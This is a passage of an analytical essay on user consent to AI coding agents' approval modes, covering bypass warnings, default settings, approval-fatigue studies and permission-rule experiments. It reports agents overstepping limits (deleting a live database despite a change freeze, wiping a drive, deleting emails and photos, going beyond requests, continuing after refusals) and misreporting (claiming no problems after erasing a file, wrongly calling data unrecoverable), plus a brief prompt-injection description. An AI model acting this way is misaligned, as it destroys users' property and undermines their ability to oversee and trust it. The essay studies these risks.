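| Claude Code in the terminal: bypass mode | Dialog | Once, as of September 2026 | Damage, in the 2025 text |
| Claude Code on the desktop: bypass mode | Dialog | Each session, as of February 2026 | None |
| Visual Studio Code: Allow all and Autopilot | Documentation, with a separate dialog | Dialog on first selection | "Potentially destructive actions" |
| Kilo Code: auto-approval | Documentation | Whenever someone opens the page | Data loss and file corruption |
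| CoCo: Bypass Approvals | Documentation | Whenever someone opens the page | Destructive changes |

The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because vendors are usually franker in documentation than in a dialog. Anthropic wrote in its launch post for auto mode that skipping permissions can have "dangerous and destructive outcomes". But if hardly anyone opens a licence agreement, few users will probably read these franker warnings either. They belong in the dialog, where a sentence such as Snowflake's would fit easily.

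Even the best of these sentences leaves out whether the files the agent can reach exist anywhere else, which is what the user most needs to work out. A dialog could include that question, or the software could sometimes check. Claude Code already checks for uncommitted work before some destructive commands in auto mode, so a bypass warning that read "this folder has 214 files with no saved version" seems plausible. Like a browser warning, it would appear because the software had found something.

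Snowflake also advises turning the mode on only "when you understand what the agent is about to do". Taken literally, this advice rules out most uses of a permissive mode, because people choose one so they don't have to follow each step.

### What "dangerously" and "YOLO" convey

Many users never read a warning's text but do see the setting's name. The word "dangerously" appears every time someone types the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions` in full, even after the warning dialog no longer shows.

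A name like this shows that there is a risk, perhaps a large one, but not what kind of risk it is or who faces it, so readers fill in the rest themselves. Rob Cressy, who uses Claude Code to build his website, publish blog posts and make dashboards, acknowledges on his site that the setting's name sounds scary. He decides that the warning is meant for enterprise developers and reasons that the downside for him is a line of code he would need to change.

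Cressy has clearly thought about the warning, which is more than most of Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's students did. He may be right about his own risk if he keeps good backups. But the loss he describes is a mistake in what the agent writes, and the mode's name gave him no reason to think about what the agent might delete or publish. His position is much like that of the owner of our small website, whose customer list was in the project folder. If valid consent requires only a fair opportunity to understand, his consent is probably valid. If it requires him to know what he is risking, its validity depends on facts about his files that the name didn't lead him to check.

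Others think the label exaggerates. Granola's *--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode* argues that colleagues who don't use the flag are more worrying than those who do, because after a run of prompts they approve everything anyway while believing they are in control. The title is deliberately provocative, and whether per-action approval works that badly is a separate question. But a reader persuaded by the post would take the word "dangerously" as a sign that the vendor is being overcautious, so the warning would be of little use to them when it is accurate.

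OpenAI's Codex has a similar flag, `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, which OpenAI marks "not recommended". Codex also accepts `--yolo` in its place, short for "you only live once", a slang excuse for recklessness. The short form still suggests a risk, but as a joke, and it omits the word "dangerously" and any mention of the sandbox the user is removing. Visual Studio Code offers the commands `/yolo` and `/autoApprove` for the same change. Because `/autoApprove` sounds like a convenience, two users could make the same choice after typing names that suggest different levels of risk.

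OpenAI's undated help page *Elevated Risk labels* describes a more systematic label, a shield icon with an exclamation mark, for features whose risks the industry has not yet fully addressed. The most common of these risks is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. When a developer gives Codex network access, the settings screen shows the label beside an explanation of what will change and when such access is appropriate. This is better than an adjective alone because the developer gets the information when making the choice.

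The emphasis on prompt injection could mislead people about the other main danger, though, which is that the agent misunderstands an instruction. An agent that misunderstands "tidy this project" can delete a user's folder without any attacker, but someone who learns that the risk comes from attackers may think she is safe on a private project with no outside content.

### Whether a default is a choice

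All these warnings assume that the user has selected a mode. In August 2026, many people began starting in auto mode without selecting it, and Anthropic notified them of this in the product. The best-known ruling on consent by default comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union, in a case about cookies.

Planet49, a German company, ran an online lottery in 2013. The entry form had two tick boxes below the name and address fields. The first was empty, and entrants had to tick it to take part, which meant agreeing to hear from sponsors. The second was already ticked, and unless entrants unticked it, Planet49 would place cookies on their computers to track their browsing and target advertising. A federation of German consumer organisations sued, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice referred the case to the EU court.

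In a case about an online lottery run by Planet49, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on 1 October 2019 that a pre-ticked box does not give valid consent to cookies. European law requires users to actively indicate their wishes, and leaving a box ticked does not do that. The court added that nobody could objectively tell whether a user who left the box ticked had agreed, since they might not have read the accompanying text or even noticed the box. Pressing the button to enter the lottery did not count as consent either, because it showed only that the user wanted to take part, and consent to cookies had to be specific. The court also required websites to tell visitors how long the cookies would operate and whether third parties could access them.

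The ruling concerns cookies and interprets laws that expressly require consent before a website stores information on someone's device. No comparable rule requires Anthropic to get consent before changing its product's starting mode. A vendor may choose a default for many reasons without claiming that anyone agreed to it.

The reasoning is still useful when someone does make that claim. The one-time notice in the terminal and its equivalent in the Visual Studio Code extension, a card that stays until the user dismisses it, give Anthropic no more evidence of agreement than the lottery's box gave Planet49. Typing a request and pressing Enter shows that the user wants the work done, and she may close the card only to get it out of the way.

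Timing may make the notice easier to miss. According to the September documentation, the first session after installing or upgrading to a version with the new default could still start in Manual mode if certain settings had not arrived from Anthropic's servers in time. A new user could therefore have learned in her first session that the agent asks before acting, then found in her second that it no longer did.

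Users who had saved a different default were better off because Claude Code asked them whether to switch. A user who answers yes has made an active and specific choice, as the EU court required. Anthropic could ask everyone the same question. Each user would have to click once, and there would be a record of who had decided. Some people would answer without reading, as Böhme and Köpsell's users did, so the record would be stronger evidence that users made a choice than that they understood it. Anthropic promised to email administrators at large companies before the default changed.

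Choosing another setting can also determine the approval mode. In the Agents window of Visual Studio Code, a user can have the agent work in a worktree, a separate working copy of the project. Microsoft says these sessions always use "Allow all". The pairing is sensible because a separate copy makes some mistakes easier to undo. But a user who picks a worktree is choosing where the agent works, and the EU court would not have taken that as specific agreement to let every command run.

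The court's requirement to disclose duration and access would work well for agents. Snowflake tells users that changing CoCo's mode affects the current chat and all later ones until they change it back. A notice about auto mode could give the same information and list the connected services the agent can now use without asking.

Arguably, the Planet49 standard has not served people well even where it applies. It helped to produce the banners that Nouwens and colleagues collected, which most visitors dismiss as fast as they can. If every vendor had to obtain an active click for every default, users would face many questions about settings they don't care about. It would be better for vendors to ask only about defaults that change who checks a destructive action, and to stop describing the rest as choices.

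### What researchers have yet to measure

After a workshop in March 2026, Jenkins and colleagues wrote that no one had yet systematically examined agents from the standpoint of users' security and privacy. That still seems true of warnings about approval modes. No one appears to have published data on how many people decline the bypass dialog, how long they look at it, or what they remember of it a week later. Nor has anyone reported whether users who start in auto mode by default can name the mode they are in. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers measured how they responded to a single dangerous command, not whether they understood a setting.

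A vendor could test whether people understand the warning with a fairly simple experiment. It could randomly show new users of bypass mode one of three dialogs: the current one, one that names deletion and disclosure as risks, and one that also reports how many files in the folder have no saved version. It could record how many people turned back, and a week later ask all of them whether the agent can delete a file that exists nowhere else. The follow-up question is essential because the browser studies show that a dialog can change what people do without improving their understanding.

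The result would also help settle how much weight a user's acceptance deserves. If most people who accepted the current dialog could describe the danger, the vendor would have good grounds for treating their click as informed. If people could describe it only after seeing the version that names the losses, users who had accepted the vaguer version could reasonably object that the vendor knew how to explain the danger to them and hadn't done so.

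## Whether approving each action protects users better

A user who misread a warning could have stayed in Manual mode, where the agent shows each action before taking it. Approving each action is informed only if users read the prompts and the prompts tell them what they need to know. Evidence from 2026 casts doubt on both conditions, though critics of permissive modes often treat Manual mode as the informed alternative.

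### What a 97% approval rate can show

People approve nearly everything a coding agent asks them to approve. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic data cited in *the human in the loop illusion*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article on the launch of auto mode. By August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. In one week of interactive command-line sessions inside Amazon, Giri and Raina found that Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of its actions and that users approved 97.1% of those requests.

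Anthropic attributes these figures largely to approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many prompts. The approval rate alone doesn't prove this. Suppose a user answers 1,000 prompts, of which 30 should be refused. Her approval rate is 97% whether she reads every prompt and refuses exactly those 30 or reads none and refuses 30 at random, but in the second case she stops only about one of the 30 bad actions.

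Users probably should approve most prompts, as Anthropic accepts. In a quick test, one Amazon employee counted 15 approval requests for basic things such as `ls`, which only lists the files in a folder. If only five prompts in 1,000 were dangerous, a user who approved 97% of prompts would refuse at least 25 harmless ones, which hardly suggests that she is approving by reflex.

The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. The refusal rate fell by more than half, which could be due to fatigue or to better models that propose fewer bad actions. Standing approvals should have lowered the approval rate, because they remove routine commands and leave the more doubtful ones for the user. Some of the people most tired of prompts had also moved to bypass mode and no longer appeared in the figures.

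Anthropic's better evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Both figures come from users of the same product, so a general habit of saying yes to Claude can't explain the difference.

A plan is easier to judge than a command because it arrives once, before the work begins, and describes in ordinary language what the agent would do. A user who knows what she wants built can see whether the plan would produce it. But she may reject a safe plan because she wants a different design or a smaller job, so the 39% figure shows that people read plans for their content but is weak evidence of whether they would notice a risk.

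Plans also leave out the details that often cause the damage. "Remove unused folders" may be a sensible step even if the agent is wrong about which folders are unused. Approving a plan still comes closer to consent than choosing a mode does, because only the plan describes the work.

### An experiment with planted commands

To test whether people notice a dangerous prompt, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they were told was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage.

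The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, and the other entries in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

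The testers caught little of what the model missed. They refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. Having a tester check everything auto mode allowed would have raised the total from 937 to 943.

Testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. A user who gets one prompt every two minutes would reach 50 in under two hours.

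Approval fatigue predicts this decline, although testers who had answered 50 prompts may have differed from the others in other ways, such as working faster. Fatigue can't fully explain why testers approved dangerous commands, though, because those who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of them. Showing people fewer prompts would help, but it wouldn't be enough to make most of them notice a dangerous command.

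These rates change the earlier calculation about the researcher with the only copy of her data. She stood to lose an average of $100 a day without prompts, and answering them cost her $20 a day. The prompts are therefore worth it only if she catches at least one ruinous command in five. If she catches 13.6%, they save her $13.60 a day. Confirming only irreversible steps, twice a day, would cost her $2. If those confirmations covered every ruinous command and she caught 17% of them, they would save her $17 a day. Poor detection is therefore a strong reason not to ask about every action, but a much weaker reason not to ask about the few that are irreversible.

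The experiment has serious limits. Anthropic commissioned it and published the result while making auto mode the default. The testers had none of their own files at risk, so they may reasonably not have cared about a destructive command in a stranger's test environment. They were paid to get through a coding task, and Anthropic doesn't say how much programming they knew. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

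Anthropic's account of the experiment also omits the false-alarm rate, which is how often testers and auto mode refused harmless commands. A useless reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100% on this test.

These problems probably don't account for the whole gap. Even if people were four times as alert with their own files, they would have caught only 54%. The exact figures shouldn't be applied to ordinary users, but the experiment is good evidence that people can approve a plainly dangerous command when it appears among routine ones.

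Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that allowed this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

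These users did have something at stake, which makes the comparison a useful supplement. But it is weaker in other respects, because the users chose their own modes and flagged sessions aren't typical. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode than in manual mode, auto mode would look safer than it was.

Neither study supports bypass mode, which would not have stopped any of the 1,053 planted commands. A user choosing between bypass mode and Manual is safer with Manual, even if she reads its prompts badly.

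### What the prompt leaves out

Even careful readers can approve something harmful, because a prompt usually shows a command but not what it will do. Zhong and colleagues found such uninformative prompts in 31 of their 290 reports of agents misusing files.

When an agent asks to run `python3 setup.py`, a common way to install software, the prompt gives the name of a script, and approving it allows whatever the script contains. The prompt would look the same if the script copied the user's login key to a stranger. The user could read the file first, but few people would do that each time an agent installs something, and fewer still could follow everything the script calls on.

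The same problem affects `cargo build`, which compiles a Rust program. Compiling can run small scripts from the outside packages the program depends on. A script from a tampered package can read the user's private key and change her shell settings while the prompt shows only an ordinary build. The agent doesn't detect what happened either. In one of the reports, it erased a file and immediately afterward reported that no problems had occurred.

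Long commands are also hard to judge because users must know shell syntax to find the relevant information, even when all of it is shown. In another example, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a command that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word, and then searched for both words to confirm the result. The prompt also included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, the part of the command that edits a file in place. A user who wanted only one word changed could easily have chosen that option and given standing approval for edits to other files.

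Approving a prompt like this technically allows the agent to go ahead, but the user may be consenting to much less than the agent can then do. When she approves `python3 setup.py`, the evidence suggests that she wants the software installed and accepts the usual side effects, but not that she agrees to give away her key. On Dougherty's account of the scope of consent, the theft is as far outside what she permitted as if she had never seen a prompt.

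### How practitioners say they decide

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked people who use agents at work how they handle approval requests. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

About 48% of respondents said they read requests carefully, a third skim them, 32% check which file the request names, a quarter look at the command or its title, and 21% approve by default. Respondents could choose several answers, and many evidently review requests differently at different times. About 77% look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected.

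A high approval rate is less worrying than it looks if people save their attention for risky prompts, since a user could approve a hundred test runs and still stop at a deletion. But Anthropic's testers mostly failed to stop at a command chosen for being clearly dangerous. The testers were a different group from the people who reported being selective, and people tend to overstate their own diligence. Nearly three quarters of the survey respondents believed they fully understood what their agents do, while almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves, described partial understanding or none.

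A third of the respondents admitted they had become less careful over time, and deadlines made this worse. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work said, "I'm not going to read anything". Another found that approving requests one by one "defeats the point of being faster". These people said yes because they were short of time and it was the quickest way to continue, not because they had decided that the agent was trustworthy.

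Salerno and colleagues warn vendors not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. A system that learned from a tired user's clicks would infer that she wanted the agent to do more without asking. The same caution applies to the "don't ask again" button. Pressing it is a real choice, but after forty prompts the user may want little more than for the prompts to stop.

Respondents were much firmer about what they would refuse.

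| Request | Would never grant it |
|---|---|
| Access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Root or `sudo` access, which gives control of the whole machine | 56.1% |
| Deleting files | 23.4% |

In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% of respondents said they were less likely to agree to a deletion than to other requests, and 67% were less likely to agree to anything that didn't fit the task. Almost all (98%) were more comfortable with read-only access. The sample isn't representative, because the researchers recruited through their own contacts and social media, and over half of the respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil. But the answers support the idea that people have limits in mind before they see any prompt.

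A refusal can be as unclear as an approval. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex while it was debugging. Codex then stopped asking and continued another way, and he couldn't tell whether the new approach respected his refusals. Someone who refuses to let an agent read a password file may mean "don't open that file" or "don't do anything that needs my password", and a prompt with two buttons can't record which. Other interviewees described agents that stayed within their permissions but changed projects or files nobody had mentioned.

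### Plain prompts and advance rules

Users might be better protected if prompts described consequences instead of commands, or if users wrote down their limits once instead of approving each action. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested both ideas on 113 people who don't work in software.

Each participant supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which eleven were necessary for what the participant had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, which served the general goal but went beyond the request. The assistant might buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old timesheet, post publicly about the trip or read the participant's private messages.

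One group approved or refused each of the 18 actions. In a second group, a model allowed eight routine actions and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. A third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. The few actions outside these categories ran automatically.

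| | Approve every action | Model passes on doubtful actions | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when a prompt showed overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Writing rules in advance gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, the rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 32 points. They also blocked less than the second design, but that difference wasn't reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants using the second design made every decision about overreach themselves, so their results don't show how well a reviewer that decides alone would have done.

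The rules failed mostly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision to a prompt later in the day. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 when prompted, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. The clearest case is private information, where every action was overreach. A "never" rule would have blocked nothing legitimate there, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

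Choosing "ask" was reasonable for people who couldn't know what would come up that day, and blanket "never" rules did block 11 actions that the participants' own requests required. But "ask" protects users only if they then refuse the actions they don't want. Before the simulation, participants had also said how they would treat particular examples. When an action resembled one they had said they would never allow, but their own rule was "ask", they approved it in 24 of 56 cases.

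Yan couldn't explain why the people with rules approved more at the prompt. Selection explains part of the difference, because those most opposed to an action could write a "never" rule and so weren't asked about it. It can't explain all of it, since the rules blocked less overreach overall, even counting the automatic refusals. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. All three groups reported feeling in control, including the one with the weakest protection.

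Not every approval here was necessarily a mistake. Yan counted an action as overreach if the original request didn't cover it, but a traveller offered a lounge pass may decide she wants one. If the prompt states the price and she says yes, the purchase is no longer unauthorized. Nearly 90% of the first group let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked for but few people would mind. It is more troubling that 35% of the first group, and 74% of those who saw the prompt under an "ask" rule, let the assistant read the private messages.

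People who answered every prompt still stopped about 60% of the overreach, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. Yan's prompts gave the amount or the recipient in everyday words, there were only 18 of them, and supervising was the participants' whole job. In a coding session, the prompts are technical and the user is trying to finish something else. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell how much the wording contributed, but they suggest that people can exercise judgment when they understand the action they are asked to approve.

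The study was small, lasted about 11 minutes on average, and involved no real money or messages. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the original random assignment had ended, although the result was similar without them.

### Asking at intermediate points

Asking the user only at a few chosen moments also reduces the burden. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) works out how to choose those moments to save the user's time.

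They first watched eight people use commercial agents. Participants typically looked at the result and, if it was wrong, searched back through the steps for the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid everything from there. In 5 of 40 trials, they failed to identify an error even though they were looking for errors. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one participant said that if she had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself".

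Small error rates add up over a long task. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one mistake spoils what follows, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is *p*ⁿ. A shopping task with an 87.5% success rate per step has a 59% chance of getting through four steps without a mistake, but only about a 34% chance of getting through eight.

The expected cost of waiting until a given step to ask is roughly

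time to confirm + chance of an error × (time to find it + time to correct it + time to redo the work)

Asking more often increases the first term and reduces the others. In the shopping task, the agent takes 20 seconds to redo each step. If it makes a mistake in step one and the user checks only at the end, redoing the eight steps takes 160 seconds. If she checks after step four, redoing four steps takes 80 seconds. Zhou and colleagues' method works backwards from the end of the task to find the set of checks with the lowest expected total.

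They then compared these scheduled checks with a single check at the end, using 48 participants and simulated tasks in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Scheduled checks cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. They saved about 29% of the time when the agent went wrong early, but made the task slightly longer when it went wrong late. Each check also took 38% less time, because the participant had only a few recent steps to consider.

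The study didn't include a group that approved every step, so it can't show that scheduled checks are better than Manual mode. It also measured time and preference, not harm prevented. The model assumes that any mistake can be fixed by redoing the step, which works for a wrong item in a shopping basket but not for a deleted folder with no copy. Zhou and colleagues suggest requiring checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is, because a schedule designed to save time might otherwise place the next check after the deletion.

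Their results do support a review at the start, when a misunderstanding is easiest to fix. They recommend showing the user a structured plan before the agent acts, because early errors often come from badly communicated goals. Together with the 39% of plans that Claude Code's users reject, this suggests a workable arrangement in which the user approves the plan, checks again at a few points where the work could have gone wrong, and answers a separate question before the agent does anything irreversible. Nobody has yet tested that combination against per-action approval with people's own files.

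### If the careful mode is poorly informed too

Some people still prefer to keep a person involved in every sensitive decision. Wang and colleagues argue that human participation is indispensable because the user has information that no model can work out from her request. Only she knows whether "clean up old branches" includes the ones on the server. If she also writes a rule herself, such as one that lets the agent read only one folder, a program can apply it without guessing. But Wang and colleagues agree that constant requests for approval turn people into "OK-button machines", and they blame the design of the approval prompts.

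They argue convincingly that the information has to come from the user, but their argument is a weaker defence of current prompts, which seldom ask for it. Only the user can answer a question like "Do you want the remote branches deleted as well?" A prompt that just displays the delete command leaves her to notice that the agent has misunderstood. Claude Code's auto mode discourages clarifying questions as well as approval prompts, and losing the questions may matter more for consent.

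If users' approvals of individual actions are often poorly informed, a user who switches to auto mode gives up less protection than critics suppose. Many users would have decided mostly by reflex, and on Anthropic's figures they would have stopped about one dangerous command in seven. Critics tend to compare the one vague choice of auto mode with a long series of considered decisions, which many users would not have made. So if someone loses her files in auto mode, it is a weak reply to say that she would have been safe with the prompts on.

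The same evidence weakens a vendor's reply of "you approved it" to a complaint about Manual mode. When a user has already clicked to approve fifty actions and the prompt doesn't describe the next command's effects, another click is weak evidence that she agreed to the result. If choosing a mode is weak consent because it is too general, approving a script by name is weak consent for a similar reason, even though it happens just before the action.

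Auto mode may protect a user more reliably than she protects herself, but this does not make her consent to a permissive mode any better informed. Its better record counts in its favour for those who think weak consent can be enough when other safeguards support it. The record makes no difference to those who require an autonomous authorization, and most approvals in Manual mode fail their test as well.

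Averages also obscure the users who do read the prompts. The 143 testers who refused the planted command were paying attention, and a developer like them has reason to want every prompt. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems customers are using. That advice makes sense for someone who knows those systems well and has only a few changes to inspect, though it is in some tension with Anthropic's own experiment.

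How strongly an approval shows consent depends on the particular prompt. If the website's owner approves the third prompt of the morning, and it states that a folder of customer records will go on the public site, she has clearly authorized that, as far as it is hers to authorize. If the prompt is the sixtieth and shows only the name of a deployment script, her approval authorizes a deployment and probably nothing more. A vendor could record what each prompt displayed and how many came before it, which would be better evidence after a loss than the click alone.

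## Whether users could have foreseen the losses

When an agent destroys a user's files, other people often say the user should have foreseen it. Whether the user could have depends on which approval mode they had chosen, what they had asked the agent to do, and what they had been told could go wrong. Published accounts of real losses include some of this information but often omit the approval mode.

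### What 290 reports can show

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were issues filed on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US database of security flaws. Only 158 of the 290 reports describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness without showing that it hurt anyone.

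In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the approval prompts contained too little information. Six reports involve both problems.

The 80 reports make up 28% of the collection, and about a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, but the similarity of these figures doesn't show that bypass mode is about as safe as other modes. The reports cover 13 agents, many describe no damage, and people who post complaints may not mention their mode. Most importantly, nobody knows how many sessions in each mode ended without trouble. For the same reason, the 97 reports about Claude Code and the 28 about GitHub Copilot don't show that Claude Code is more dangerous. It may have more users, or users who are quicker to complain in public.

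Zhong and colleagues also left out cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action, so their collection can't show what share of all destructive actions went beyond the user's request.

It is better evidence of what can go wrong. In 50 reports, the agent understood the task but went beyond it. One agent, for example, deleted all of a project's code when asked to delete only the files it had created. In another 56, the agent failed to follow an explicit instruction. Of the incidents and demonstrated attacks, 42% affected something outside the project folder. A user who thinks of the agent as working inside that folder would probably not expect this.

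### Five losses

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software entrepreneurs, was building a product with the AI agent of Replit, an online programming service. The agent deleted his live database, destroying more than 1,200 records, even though he had ordered a freeze on all changes. According to the Japanese technology site @IT, he had told it eleven times not to change anything. SFist (2025) reports that his instructions also required it to show him every proposed change first. The software did not enforce these written instructions, so they worked only if the model followed them. It is not known which approval mode he was using. He did have some warning, since Tom's Hardware reports that he was complaining of "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites" before the deletion.

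Four months later a Greek photographer, Tassos M., was using Antigravity, Google's coding agent, to build an app that would sort his pictures by rating. He had turned on Turbo mode, in effect a bypass mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) notes that he was not a developer and knew only a little about programming. While clearing the app's temporary files, the agent ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, which erases the whole D: drive and skips the Recycle Bin. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to an error in handling quotation marks and report that a feature called SafeToAutoRun bypassed approval. They may be describing Turbo mode, but either way the command ran without his approval.

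Summer Yue is a director of alignment at Meta, where her job is to make AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she connected OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that had managed a small test inbox well for weeks, to her main inbox. She asked what it would archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", the opposite of a permissive mode. According to TechBriefly (2026), it deleted more than 200 emails, and she had to run to her computer because she couldn't stop it from her phone. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records her explanation that the agent lost the instruction during context compaction, when software condenses a long session to make room for more text. It is unknown which approval setting, if any, was on.

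In the same month Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, did approve a prompt. dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files* reports that he had asked Cowork to organise his wife's desktop, and it requested permission to delete what it had identified as "temporary Microsoft Office files". By the agent's own account, quoted by Futurism, its script then ran a delete command on a folder it had taken to be empty. The folder held about 15 years of family photographs.

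The loss with the most files has the weakest evidence, a Reddit post that its writer has since deleted. The story reached the press by early October 2026. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that the developer, whom the agent addressed as Craig, had given Claude Code eleven repairs to make to his software for analysing stock options. He told it to work on copies, not the originals. Ten repairs went well. For the last, the agent had to rebuild a test copy of the project, and it wrote its own script to delete the old one. The old copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to another place on the computer. The script followed them into the live project. In 103 seconds it deleted 48,218 live files along with the 7,332 in the test copy. Craig's approval mode is unknown, although auto mode had been the default on several paid plans since August.

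Agents' apologies are poor evidence in these cases, because a model's explanation after the event may be wrong about both the cause and what the user had allowed. When Tassos asked whether he had ever given permission to delete the drive, Antigravity replied that he absolutely had not, but this apparent confession could be mistaken. Replit's agent was wrong when it told Lemkin that nobody could recover his database, which he then recovered.

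### Foreseeing a kind of loss and foreseeing an event

None of the five users could have foreseen the specific event, but most had some reason to expect the kind of loss they suffered. A user may know that an agent could delete files, for example, without knowing that it will delete particular files in a particular way.

| Loss | Approval mode | What pointed towards this kind of loss | What pointed the other way | The data afterwards |
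|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Unknown | The same agent's earlier overwrites | A freeze on changes | Restored |
| Antigravity, November 2025 | Turbo, a bypass mode | The agent's freedom to run commands | A routine request | Mostly copied on another drive |
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | Unknown | The user's professional knowledge | Weeks of good results on a test inbox | Unknown |
| Cowork, February 2026 | Asked before this deletion | A prompt about deleting files | The prompt mentioned only temporary files | Restored |
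| Claude Code, autumn 2026 | Unknown | More than a year of published incidents | An order to leave the originals alone | Lost, according to the post |

According to Volný's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, the agent's script in Craig's case included a guard against following symbolic links, which are another kind of pointer to files elsewhere. The guard did not stop it from following junctions. If even a script written with this sort of danger in mind left that route open, it would be unreasonable to blame a user who never saw the script for not foreseeing it.

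Users can lose files even when they are thinking hard about deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes an incident from August 2026. The developer clearly had this kind of loss in mind, since the safeguards were meant to prevent it, but he still did not know which command would cause it.

Whether users could have foreseen a loss also depends on how broadly the loss is described. Everyone foresees that something may go wrong. Fewer foresee that an agent may delete files outside the folder it is working in, and hardly anyone foresees that it may do so through a junction. A vendor defending itself will therefore prefer the broadest description, and a user who has lost her files will prefer the narrowest.

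A sensible test is whether the description would help the user protect herself. If she reads that "the agent may delete files anywhere on this computer", she can work out that moving her photographs to another folder won't protect them, but that copying them to a disk and unplugging it will. She couldn't work that out from "something may go wrong". A warning about junctions would add little for most people, because the same precaution protects against that risk too.

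By this test, Tassos probably lacked the knowledge he needed. Techlomedia's *Google's Antigravity AI wiped a full drive* reports that he expected the model to be smart enough to avoid serious mistakes. Google may have encouraged this expectation by advertising Antigravity as "built for user trust" and, as Windows Central points out, by marketing it to hobbyists as well as professional developers.

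### How much foresight each position requires

The view that choosing a permissive mode is valid consent requires the user to have foreseen only the kind of loss, or to have had a fair chance to foresee it. Of the five, Tassos fits this view best, because he is the only one known to have used a bypass mode. He also accepted some of the responsibility. But if he was thinking only of damage to a small app, he had not considered the risk to everything else on the drive.

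Critics' stronger objection is that the user couldn't know how likely the loss was, which can't be determined even from the 290 reports. Requiring the user to foresee the event itself would be asking too much, since no homeowner who hires a builder could meet that standard.

Those who think the consent is real but limited in scope distinguish foreseeing a loss from permitting it. Lemkin foresaw that the agent might make changes he didn't want, which is presumably why he kept forbidding them. He and Yue can both agree that they should have seen the losses coming and still say that they never allowed them. Davidov did give permission, but only to delete temporary Office files, so his "yes" didn't cover the photographs. Some of the photographs were presumably his wife's, so he may not have had the authority to approve their deletion anyway.

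Broad consent also relies on an overseer to deal with particular events, so the user needs to foresee only the kind of loss. Lemkin's instructions did not provide for an overseer. He only repeated his orders to the agent that later broke them. Yue meant to check the agent's actions herself, but it did not wait for her.

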